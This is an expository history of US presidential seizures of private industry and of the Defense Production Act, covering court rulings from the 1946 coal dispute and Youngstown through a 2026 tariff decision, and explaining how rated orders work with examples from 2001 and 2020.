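Even with the new law in place, another dispute stopped production in the soft-coal mines, and Truman seized most of them on May 21, 1946. Eight days later his interior secretary, Julius Krug, signed a contract with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers. It gave the miners a substantial raise, a new safety code, a welfare and retirement fund, and a medical fund. The government ended the dispute largely by agreeing to terms that the mine owners had vigorously opposed. The owners were not parties to the contract.

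In October Lewis asked to renegotiate. Krug replied that the contract lasted as long as the government held the mines, and that any new deal was a matter for the owners. On November 15 Lewis announced that the union would terminate the contract at midnight on November 20. The miners traditionally did not work without a contract, so this amounted to calling a strike. On November 18 a federal court ordered him to withdraw the notice. He ignored the order, and by midnight on the 20th the mines that supplied most of the country's soft coal were idle.

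The court found Lewis and the union in contempt. The judge considered a fine of $250,000 for each day of the strike, according to the newspaper report *Heavily Fined*. On December 4 he fined the union $3.5 million, which equals that rate for 14 days. A union lawyer called the union's fine "cruel and inhuman." The judge also fined Lewis $10,000. Three days later Lewis called the miners back to work, although neither he nor the union had yet paid.

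In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the contempt findings. The union relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which largely bars federal courts from issuing injunctions in labor disputes. It argued that the miners still worked for private companies, since the same managers ran the mines and the government took none of the earnings. Chief Justice Fred Vinson replied that the government had negotiated the miners' contract itself and could dismiss the managers. He also quoted Lewis's description of the miners as men "who now serve the Government of the United States." He concluded that the miners were government employees for the purposes of the case, and that the 1932 Act did not restrict the government in disputes with its own workforce.

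Vinson added that the punishment could stand even if this reading of the Act was wrong. A court can order the parties to leave things as they are while it decides whether it has jurisdiction. Lewis and the union should have challenged the order in court rather than disobeyed it.

The court nevertheless considered the union's fine excessive. It ordered the union to pay $700,000 as punishment for what it had already done. To press the union to comply, the court made the other $2.8 million due only if the union failed to withdraw the termination notice within five days of the court's formal mandate. The court upheld the $10,000 fine on Lewis.

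Because the token seizure had made the government the miners' employer, the government could obtain an injunction that the mine owners could not have. But the seizure had not kept the miners at work, and the strike ended only when the union faced ruinous fines.

### Who paid for a losing mine

The government's claim to be the miners' employer cost it money. Pewee Coal, a small mine operator, lost $36,128.96 while the government held its mine for about five months in 1943. It sued for the whole amount as just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the court attributed to government operation, and left the company to bear the remaining $33,887.70. Most of the award came from a War Labor Board recommendation on vacation pay and on refunds of charges such as the rent for miners' lamps.

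When the government appealed, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it had taken Pewee's property. Justice Hugo Black wrote that they could not assume the ceremonies of 1943 had been a sham. The court upheld the award by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why.

Black and three colleagues reasoned that the government, like anyone else who runs a business, normally takes the profits and bears the losses. It therefore did not matter whether Pewee would have lost more without the seizure. On this reasoning Pewee might have recovered its whole loss, but it had not appealed against the smaller award. An owner could agree to bear the losses itself, so the result might differ where a company had accepted terms like those in the 1946 coal regulations.

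Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought Black's rule would be disastrous if the government had to take over a railroad or coal mine with a long record of losses. He would have made the government pay only for losses it had caused. The vacation pay qualified because Pewee had no legal or business need to grant it. The four dissenters objected that nobody had shown that Pewee could have reopened without these concessions, or what a continued strike would have cost it. Reed's narrower rule was therefore the most a majority supported. Under that rule, the government could expect to pay little if it left a failing business largely unchanged, but it would probably have to cover the extra cost if it raised wages.

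### What the seizures changed

The miners' lawyers told the Supreme Court that the government's role in the mines was "for the most part fictional and for the remainder nominal only." That was a fair description of daily management, but officials sometimes intervened even in companies that cooperated. Supervisors at newly seized plants were often eager to punish strikers, so in some cases the Army insisted on approving any serious disciplinary action during the first few days.

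Seizure had a greater effect on pay and union rights. The 1946 coal contract is the clearest example, but the Army also enforced terms that the owners of S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward had rejected. It gave Montgomery Ward's unions information the company had withheld about individual wage rates. But the Army generally tried to stay neutral and rarely asked for changes on its own initiative. Managers tried to use its presence to get rid of troublemakers, and unions tried to use it to get rid of hostile supervisors.

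The effect on output depended on whether people came to work. When the Salem tanneries reopened two days after their seizure, 82 percent of the workforce reported. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* calls seizure an "unqualified success" in maintaining production. That is the Army's judgment of its own operations, and it does not cover the coal mines, which the Interior Department ran. But the same history considers seizure effective in enforcing labor rulings only for as long as the government stayed.

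The War Department never considered seizure an adequate answer to labor shortages and strikes. It wanted a national service law that would let the government assign civilians to jobs, much as the draft assigned men to the armed forces. Roosevelt asked Congress for such a law in January 1944, but Congress never passed one. Both major union federations and the National Association of Manufacturers had opposed an earlier version, which some critics compared to slavery.

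After the war Congress let the War Labor Disputes Act expire. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 instead allowed the president to seek an injunction delaying a strike for up to 80 days. An injunction had worked against Lewis, but the new law gave the president no power to seize a struck business, so Truman had no statute comparable to the wartime act when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

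## Truman's steel seizure and the Youngstown ruling, 1952

On April 8, 1952, a few hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. His order cited no specific statute. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his powers. Its decision is still the main American authority on whether a president can seize private property in an emergency without permission from Congress.

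The United States had been fighting in Korea for almost two years. Truman had proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950, after China entered the war, and Congress had given him powers to hold down wages and prices while the country rearmed. A new steel contract therefore concerned the government as well as the companies and the union.

As the Supreme Court recounted in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the United Steelworkers gave notice on December 18, 1951 that they would strike when their contracts expired at the end of the month. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which administered the wage controls, and the union postponed its strike while the board held hearings. The board issued its report on March 20, and the union accepted its recommendations but the companies rejected them.

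The companies' objection had much to do with prices. They had asked the government to approve steep price increases, ostensibly to cover higher wages, and talks stalled when the Office of Price Stabilization cut the request back as opportunistic, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. Truman later told Congress that a large price increase was the only other way he knew to prevent a shutdown, and that his officials thought it would wreck the anti-inflation program. The government was therefore not neutral, since it was refusing the companies the prices they wanted and a seizure would let it set their workers' pay.

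### The order and the lawsuit

Truman announced the seizure in an address that evening and ordered a new round of talks in Washington (Truman Library, 1952). His order, Executive Order 10340, listed 87 companies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 10340 (1952)*. A photograph caption at the Truman Library (1952) describes Sawyer signing orders to 74 companies. The executive order let Sawyer take whichever of the listed plants he thought necessary, which may explain the difference.

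The seizure was a token one, like those of the coal mines, with the company presidents serving as operating managers for the United States. The companies could still pay dividends, but the order required Sawyer to set the terms of employment. The companies argued in court that a government-imposed wage scale would do them irreparable harm.

The next morning Truman reported to Congress. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and invited Congress to legislate if it preferred another course. He wrote again on April 21, but Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

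The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Holmes Baldridge, the assistant attorney general, told Judge David Pine that the seizure rested on the president's inherent executive powers and not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Pine rejected the claim and ordered Sawyer on April 30 to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The government held the mills for 55 days, until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2 that its claim of authority was invalid.

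The government had also argued that the courts need not yet decide whether the seizure was constitutional, because the companies could recover their losses in the Court of Claims if it proved unlawful. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover there for an unlawful taking, and that much of the damage to a working business would be difficult or impossible to measure.

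### The statutes Truman left unused

Truman could have tried several procedures that Congress had already provided. All had practical drawbacks, but their existence strongly influenced the ruling.

Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry and then sought an 80-day injunction. The first 60 days were a cooling-off period, and the other 20 were for workers to vote by secret ballot on the employers' final offer. If that failed, the president had to report to Congress with his recommendations. Congress had passed the Act over Truman's veto. He also had a reasonable objection to using it in April 1952, because the steelworkers had already stayed at work for about 100 days without a contract. His lawyers argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had delayed the strike longer than Taft-Hartley could have.

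The Court gave the most weight to Congress's refusal to include a seizure power in the Taft-Hartley Act. While debating the bill, the House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the president seize an industry threatened with a shutdown. The Senate's labor committee also considered a general seizure power and decided against it. Senator Robert Taft explained that Congress could instead pass an emergency law for a particular strike if it ever had to.

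The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to seize a plant if its producer refused a compulsory order for defense goods or failed to fill it in time. The 1940 draft law had covered only producers that refused, so the newer wording might have applied to a company that wanted to deliver but had no workers. To use the 1948 law, however, Truman would have had to place the orders, set a deadline and wait for the mills to miss it, which the government had not done. This mattered to Justice Tom Clark because Congress had provided a way to seize defense plants and the president had made no effort to follow it.

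The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government requisition equipment and acquire land and buildings through condemnation, the ordinary court process for compulsory purchase. The government's lawyers called this procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. That was probably true for an entire industry with a strike hours away, but saying so to the Court was damaging because the lawyers were conceding that Congress had set conditions and the president had found them inconvenient. The Act's title on labor disputes provided for conferences and mediation but gave no power of seizure.

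### Black's opinion

The Court ruled against Truman, 6–3. Justice Black's short majority opinion held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the order, and the government did not claim that one did.

Because no statute authorized the seizure, Truman's authority had to come from the Constitution. The government relied on his position as commander in chief and cited cases that gave military commanders broad powers in a theater of war. Black replied that such powers did not extend to taking private property at home to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also rejected the argument that the seizure fell under the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because that duty presupposes a law to execute. Like a statute, Truman's order gave reasons for a policy, announced the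 policy and authorized an official to write further rules. Black concluded that Truman had made law, which only Congress may do.

Justice Black gave little weight to earlier seizures. He wrote that even if other presidents had taken businesses without authority from Congress, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws.

Every other justice in the majority wrote separately, and several were less categorical than Black. Justice William Douglas agreed with Black and added that only the branch able to pay for a seizure could authorize one or make it lawful afterward. The Pewee Coal case had confirmed that the government must pay even for a temporary seizure, and only Congress can raise and spend money. Douglas also warned that one president might use the power to raise wages, and the next to hold them down and break unions.

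Clark thought the president had extensive authority in a grave national emergency, except where Congress had laid down procedures for that kind of crisis. Justice Harold Burton also relied on Congress's procedures, and said the case did not raise the question of what a president could do about an imminent invasion.

### Frankfurter's argument from practice

Justice Felix Frankfurter took the history of seizures more seriously than Black did. He accepted that a practice can help define the president's constitutional powers, but only if presidents have followed it systematically and without a break over a long period, and Congress has known about it and never questioned it.

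Justice Frankfurter's model was a 1915 case about public land. Congress had opened certain federal lands to private claims, but presidents had temporarily withdrawn some of that land 252 times over 80 years. The Court accepted this record as evidence that the president had the power to withdraw it.

Justice Frankfurter found little precedent for Truman's seizure of the steel mills. President Wilson had claimed authority from Congress for all eleven of his seizures of industrial facilities. Franklin Roosevelt had seized facilities twelve times before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943. Existing statutes covered three of those seizures, and another six came after Congress had declared war. Those six did not help Truman, because the government had disclaimed any reliance on powers that flow from a declared war, since Congress had never declared one in Korea. The remaining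 three, including the seizure of North American Aviation, took place between June and December 1941 and resembled Truman's. Frankfurter concluded that they were too few and too brief to establish a presidential power of seizure, and he did not say whether they had been lawful.

Since 1916, Congress had authorized seizures in at least 16 statutes, always with limits on time, circumstances or procedure. To Frankfurter, this showed that Congress regarded seizure as a drastic power and meant to control it. He concluded from the statutes and the debates of 1947 that Congress wanted the president to ask it for authority before seizing property.

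### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has been more influential than Black's. Jackson had been Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941 and had publicly defended the North American Aviation seizure, so the government quoted his arguments back to him. He replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's statements as legal authority, even if the judge had been that advocate.

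In his view the president's powers are not fixed. They grow or shrink according to what Congress has done, and he described three situations:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything that Congress can delegate to him. Wilson's takeover of the railroads under the 1916 Act is a clear example. Jackson wrote that anyone attacking a seizure of this kind in court would carry a heavy burden.
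2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which the president and Congress may both have authority or it may be uncertain which of them does. The outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. Lincoln's seizure of the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington in 1861, some months before Congress passed a law on the subject, probably belongs here.
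3. The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb." He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, less whatever power Congress has over the same subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. The government had admitted that no statute authorized it, and Congress had already passed laws on seizure, condemnation and strikes that were inconsistent with what Truman had done. The Court could therefore uphold the order only by finding that Congress had no power to control seizures of struck industries, a position Jackson rejected.

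Jackson was especially wary of the argument that Truman could seize the mills because he had sent troops to Korea who needed steel. That reasoning would let a president enlarge his power at home by committing forces abroad. Jackson also doubted that the country needed an unwritten emergency power, since Congress could grant large powers quickly and had often done so. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 statutes that gave the president special authority in an emergency or war. But Jackson did not think a court could keep power in the hands of Congress if Congress failed to use it.

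### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had ignored the emergency. He had written the 1947 opinion upholding the contempt findings against the coal miners' union, but in that case the government had held the mines under a statute.

Vinson relied heavily on sworn statements from government officials, which the companies had not contradicted. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, swore that a stoppage would immediately and seriously cut the production of weapons and munitions. Military goods were taking 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steels. Ammunition production used 35 percent of the output of another form of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. Officials also said there were no appreciable stocks of steel.

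Vinson argued in dissent that Truman had been executing the law rather than making it. Congress had ordered a huge military buildup and had also ordered the president to control inflation. A strike would have defeated the buildup, and the price increase needed to avoid one would have defeated the effort to control inflation. Seizing the mills preserved both policies until Congress could decide what to do. Vinson compared this to a court order that keeps things as they are while a case is pending. He complained that the majority's view allowed the president only to send Congress a message and wait, which he called a "messenger-boy concept" of the office.

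Vinson also read the history differently. Lincoln had acted first in 1861, and Congress had backed him later. During World War II, some members of Congress had opposed seizure bills because they believed the president already had the power. Congress had also allowed the seizure of a single plant that failed to fill an order, and Vinson saw no reason to think it would forbid a seizure when the entire industry was about to stop.

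Vinson's dissent is persuasive about the danger, but less so about what Congress wanted. The members of Congress he quoted were speaking about a world war. The Congress of 1947 was considering peacetime strikes in basic industries, and it rejected the seizure power Truman later used.

Another weakness in the comparison with a temporary court order is that Truman's order had no expiry date. Sawyer was to return the mills when he judged that the government no longer needed them, so the seizure would continue if Congress did nothing. Frankfurter expressly left open whether a president could make a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. An order written that way would have fitted Vinson's argument much better. It might have won over Frankfurter, but Truman would still have been one vote short of a majority.

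### The strike and the questions left open

After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. Vinson had correctly warned that there was no reason to expect a short strike. The strike's length does not prove Lovett's prediction about the troops, though, because an army can draw for a time on ammunition that factories have already made.

The Court ruled against Truman because Congress had not authorized the seizure. The justices did not hold that the federal government lacked the power to seize the mills. Black wrote that Congress's power to adopt such a policy was "beyond question," and Douglas had no doubt that Congress could authorize the government to take over a factory or an industry to promote industrial peace. If Congress had passed a seizure law in April 1952, the same order would have fallen into Jackson's first category, which covers presidential actions authorized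 by Congress.

The Court also did not settle whether a president may ever seize property without a statute. Black's reasoning suggests that he may not. But Clark believed that the president had emergency powers independent of statute, Jackson and Burton left room for them in other circumstances, and Frankfurter refused to say. Counting the three dissenters, seven justices did not commit to an absolute rule against such seizures.

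The Court had no reason to consider whether the government could run a steel mill. Sawyer had no steelmakers to send in. He depended on company presidents who were suing him and on a union that had agreed to delay its strike, and both cooperated because they accepted, for the time being, that the government was in charge. A token seizure gives the government little more than a legal claim to control. Once the Court rejected that claim, Sawyer had no way to keep the furnaces going. A government with its own operators inside the mills would also have lost the case, but it would have had more practical control in the meantime.

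### Dames & Moore and the Iranian claims

The Court returned to Jackson's categories in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), and this time ruled for the president. Iranians had seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and taken its staff hostage. President Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once a president has declared an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, the act lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest.

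Iran held more than 50 Americans for over 14 months. As part of the settlement that freed them, President Reagan suspended claims that American companies and citizens had brought against Iran in American courts. Dames & Moore, a company with such a claim, challenged his power to do so.

The Court found that neither IEEPA nor an older law on hostages authorized the president to suspend the claims. It still upheld the suspension, because Congress had passed related laws giving the president wide discretion in this field and had long accepted that presidents settle American citizens' claims against foreign governments. Frankfurter had found a similar argument from practice too weak in 1952, but this time there was a long practice to support it.

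The justices also adjusted Jackson's scheme, calling his categories useful but saying that a president's action usually falls somewhere on a spectrum between them (opinion text, Open Casebook). A president without specific authority can therefore sometimes rely on laws that nearly cover his action, if Congress has tolerated similar actions before and has not objected to this one.

Relying on Congress's acquiescence would have been little help to Truman, because Congress had objected in advance. It would also be a risky basis for seizing a power grid or a telephone network today. Presidents have settled foreign claims many times, but they have rarely seized American businesses in peacetime without a statute, and the Court struck down the best-known of those seizures. In Dames & Moore v. Regan, its 1981 decision on foreign claims, the Court also stressed repeatedly that its ruling was narrow.

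### The 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. He put duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10 percent on most goods from China, and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, then changed the rates many times. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs.

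Truman's lawyers had claimed an inherent presidential power, but Trump's lawyers conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) therefore depended on the wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Chief Justice John Roberts held that the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property did not include the power to tax it. IEEPA mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and the government could not name any other law in which "regulate" included taxation. When Congress had let presidents set tariffs before, it had done so explicitly and with limits. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in the nearly 50 years since its passage.

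Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read vague wording as a grant of highly consequential power. The president must instead point to clear authorization from Congress. The government asked for an exception for emergency laws, arguing that their purpose is to let a president deal with the unforeseen. Roberts refused, quoting Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

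Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the best case for the president in his dissent, arguing that Congress deliberately uses broad language in foreign affairs and that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine in that area. *Dames & Moore* was one of his main examples. He reasoned that if the general direction of the law had been enough to suspend Americans' lawsuits, an express power to regulate imports should be enough for tariffs. Roberts answered that the 1981 decision was exceedingly narrow and had nothing to do with tariffs. He added that the Court in that case had read IEEPA closely and found that its terms did not authorize suspending the lawsuits.

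Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, so its demand for clear authorization is not settled law in that field. But he and the two justices who joined him have applied the doctrine to domestic measures. If they joined Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in applying it to a seizure of domestic infrastructure, a president who based the seizure on a general word like "regulate" would probably face a more hostile court than Trump did.

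The decision left IEEPA's other powers in place, including the power to block transactions. But these apply only to property with some foreign interest, so they would be of little use against an entirely American-owned power station. The ruling also does not weaken a law that expressly authorizes the president to take a factory.

The ruling against Trump's tariffs hurt him less than the Youngstown ruling had hurt Truman. The government had already collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacements under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 expressly allows import surcharges, but caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. After losing on June 2, 1952, Truman could still have sought a Taft-Hartley injunction ordering the steelworkers back temporarily,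 but it would not have given him control of the mills or let him set wages.

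## The Defense Production Act, 1950 to 2026

The Defense Production Act is the main American law for directing private industry toward national needs. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, and gave President Truman broad control over production, prices, wages and credit. The powers were temporary. Congress at first had to renew them every year, according to *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's history of the Act prepared for the US Army.

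At the first major renewal, in 1953, Congress kept three of the Act's seven titles and let four expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of the four was the requisition title, which Truman had not used in the steel dispute.

| Title | Power granted in 1950 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders, and allocation of materials and facilities | In force |
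| II | Requisition of property | Expired in 1953 |
| III | Financial help to expand production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Expired in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Expired in 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Expired in 1953 |
| VII | General provisions, including information gathering and voluntary agreements | In force, with some parts permanent |

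### What the surviving titles allow

Title I lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract ahead of its other work, if he considers the contract necessary or appropriate for the national defense and finds the company capable of performing it. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so officials cannot use it to compel anyone to work for the company.

The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations, officials may tell a company to reserve part of its output, stop making a product or divert its plant from one use to another. Of the powers in the Act, this one comes closest to direct control over how a business operates, and courts have rarely had to decide its limits. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential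 to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market.

Title II went further by allowing the president to requisition equipment, supplies and the facilities needed to produce them, provided that the need was immediate, he had exhausted other means of getting them on fair terms, and the government paid. Even then, Congress was thinking of goods and plant rather than whole companies. The titles still in force do not authorize officials to take possession of a company, dismiss its directors or run its operations. The seizure power in the 1948 draft law survives, but it covers only orders for goods that the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program need.

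Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, promise to buy a product, or install its own equipment in a private factory. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department earmarked up to $425 million of it to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York that New York officials had opposed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million more for oil refineries. Several of the announcements came weeks before the midterm elections, in districts or states with close races. Companies that take this money accept conditions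 on how they spend it but continue to run their own plants.

Title VII lets the government demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. The government uses this power to survey industries for weak points in supply, and in 2023 used it to require reports from AI developers. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors plan together with the government's approval and gain a defense against antitrust claims. To start one, the president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. President Trump made that finding in a memorandum of June 11, 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Five days later, Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that the Pentagon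 wanted suppliers to work together on shortages. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the agreements would let suppliers "essentially collude."

Congress has also widened the purposes for which presidents can use these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists among the main amendments a broader definition of national defense, which now covers energy production, preparation for natural disasters, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A president can therefore issue an order for a power station or a hospital without citing a war.

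### How a rated order works

Officials use the Title I priority power mostly through rated orders, which are ordinary contracts or purchase orders carrying a priority rating. A 2012 executive order divides the president's authority among cabinet secretaries by subject. For example, the secretary of energy has authority over energy, the secretary of health and human services over health resources, and the secretary of commerce over most industrial goods. The Commerce Department runs the largest system and lets other departments, above all Defense, place rated orders under it. In practice, a contracting officer usually signs a rated order.

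A rated order must give its rating and delivery date, state that it is a certified defense order under the regulations, and carry an authorized person's signature. The rating is either DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over all unrated work, and a DX order, which the Defense Department reserves for its most urgent programs, also takes precedence over DO orders.

Suppose a company makes 40 electrical transformers a month and has promised all of June's output to a power utility. The Army sends it a DO order for 10 transformers, for delivery by June 30. The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, and its promise to the utility is not a valid reason to reject it. If it can make 50 transformers by running an extra shift, both customers get what they ordered. If it cannot, the utility receives 30 in June and waits for the rest. If a DX order for 35 then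 arrives, the company has to fill that first, which leaves five transformers for the Army's earlier order and none for the utility.

The company must pass the rating down to its own suppliers. If it needs copper wire for the Army's transformers, it places a rated order, and the wire maker has to fill that order before its unrated ones. One government contract can therefore change the priorities of many firms that don't deal directly with the government. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's alert to clients, says this system probably affects government contractors more widely than any other part of the Act.

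A supplier must reject a rated order if it cannot meet the delivery date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may refuse a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or an order for something it does not supply. The right to refuse orders for products it does not supply is a significant limit in an emergency, when the government may want a company to make something new. Title I itself requires only that the president find the company capable of doing the work, so officials could try to override a refusal, but they would still need the company's engineers to work out how to make the product.

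A supplier cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. In return, the Act protects it from claims by its other customers. Section 707 bars damages for any act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The utility in the example could not recover damages from the transformer company for the late delivery.

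During the Vietnam War, the government compelled companies to produce the defoliant Agent Orange. The companies later paid to settle veterans' lawsuits and asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gave them a defense against liability but no right to reimbursement.

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Where a military order also rests on the 1948 draft law, the maximum is $50,000 and three years. A large manufacturer could easily pay either fine, but its executives would probably worry more about prison and about losing later government business. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If a company defied one, the penalties for contempt could be much higher than these fines, as they were for the miners' union in 1946.

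### Gas for California, 2001

In January 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in northern California, was running out of money because it was buying electricity at soaring wholesale prices and could not pass on the full cost to its customers. Gas suppliers worried that it would not pay them, and some refused to deliver without payment in advance. A loss of gas would have left homes without heat and power stations without fuel.

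On January 19, his last full day in office, President Clinton invoked the Defense Production Act and the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978. His energy secretary, Bill Richardson, ordered the suppliers to keep selling gas to the utility. The new Bush administration extended the order for two weeks and let it expire in early February. Gas deliveries continued, and the utility used the money its gas customers owed it as security for new purchases. The utility filed for bankruptcy on April 6.

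The government was making private companies sell to another private company whose credit they no longer trusted, which left the sellers with the risk of nonpayment. Senator Phil Gramm, whose committee oversaw the Act, objected that California's difficulties were not a matter of national defense. The administration could reply that Congress had expressly written energy into the law, and that military bases in the region also needed the gas.

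The case was an easy test of government control, though, because Richardson only had to keep an existing service going for a few weeks. The gas, pipelines and staff were in place, and the suppliers had been delivering until their customer's credit failed.

### Ventilators from General Motors, 2020

In March 2020, General Motors, which had never made ventilators, began working with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator company near Seattle, to mass-produce Ventec's design as hospitals prepared for a surge of COVID-19 patients. The two companies were also negotiating price and quantity with the federal government.

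On March 27 President Trump accused General Motors of "wasting time" and directed his health secretary, Alex Azar, to use the Act to make the company accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. The companies announced the same day that they would build the machines at a General Motors plant in Kokomo, Indiana. On April 8 Azar's department signed a rated contract worth $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. General Motors delivered on time. The feared shortage had not occurred by then, and the machines went to the national stockpile.

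The order probably wasn't the reason the factory was built, since the companies had started preparing about a week earlier. The rating did give General Motors priority with parts makers, which mattered because a ventilator contains hundreds of components and manufacturers around the world were looking for them. The order may also have ended the price negotiations sooner. But the skill came from Ventec's engineers and General Motors' purchasing and production staff, who were already willing to do the work. If General Motors had refused, the government could have threatened it with fines or an injunction, but would still have had no other team ready to turn a car parts plant into a ventilator factory.

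### The meatpacking order, 2020

In April 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks among workers closed some of the largest meatpacking plants in the United States. On April 26, Tyson Foods, one of the biggest meat companies, warned in newspaper advertisements that the food supply chain was breaking. Two days later, Trump signed an executive order that many news reports described as an order to keep the plants open.

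In the order, Trump found that meat and poultry met the Act's conditions for controlling distribution in the civilian market, and he delegated his Title I authority over them to the secretary of agriculture, Sonny Perdue. He told Perdue to take all appropriate action to ensure that processors continued operating, consistent with federal health and workplace safety guidance. The order did not name a plant, set a production target or require any company to reopen. It also could not require workers to return, because Title I excludes contracts of employment.

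Perdue wrote to companies and state governors on May 5, urging plants to reopen or submit plans for doing so, and warned that he might take further action under the Act. He did not go on to issue compulsory production orders. When the families of Tyson workers who had died of COVID-19 sued the company in Texas, Tyson argued that it had been acting under federal direction and that the cases belonged in federal court. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a federal appeals court disagreed, finding that the government had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to.

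Cattle and pig slaughter reached its lowest point around the end of April, about 40 percent below the previous year's level, and recovered to near normal in June. The order probably helped by discouraging local health officials from closing plants and by giving companies an argument against closure. Companies were also putting up barriers between workers, testing them and paying attendance bonuses, so the recovery does not show how much the order contributed.

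A House subcommittee investigating the pandemic reported in 2022 that the meat industry had pressed the administration for an executive order and that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed version. The subcommittee had earlier counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at five large meat companies in the first year of the pandemic. Plant managers wanted to run their plants but lacked enough healthy people willing to stand close together on a production line.

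### Is the Act mainly a threat?

The Act may serve mainly as a bargaining tool, since companies usually cooperate before officials compel them. The Congressional Research Service has found that presidents use it sparingly outside defense procurement and investment. A company that expects a compulsory order may prefer to negotiate terms it can accept. On April 2, 2020, President Trump authorized orders against 3M, a large maker of respirator masks, and criticized it for exporting them. Four days later, 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and kept the right to supply Canada and Latin America. The government could not easily have ordered that result, because much of the production was outside the United States.

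An older case shows that the threat can work even when nobody mentions the law. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. The company blamed the military's demands for parts and labor, but officials had often made those demands by telephone or in meetings, without a formal rating. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the award. It held that section 707 could protect a company that yielded to informal pressure, because the government could issue a formal order if the company refused.

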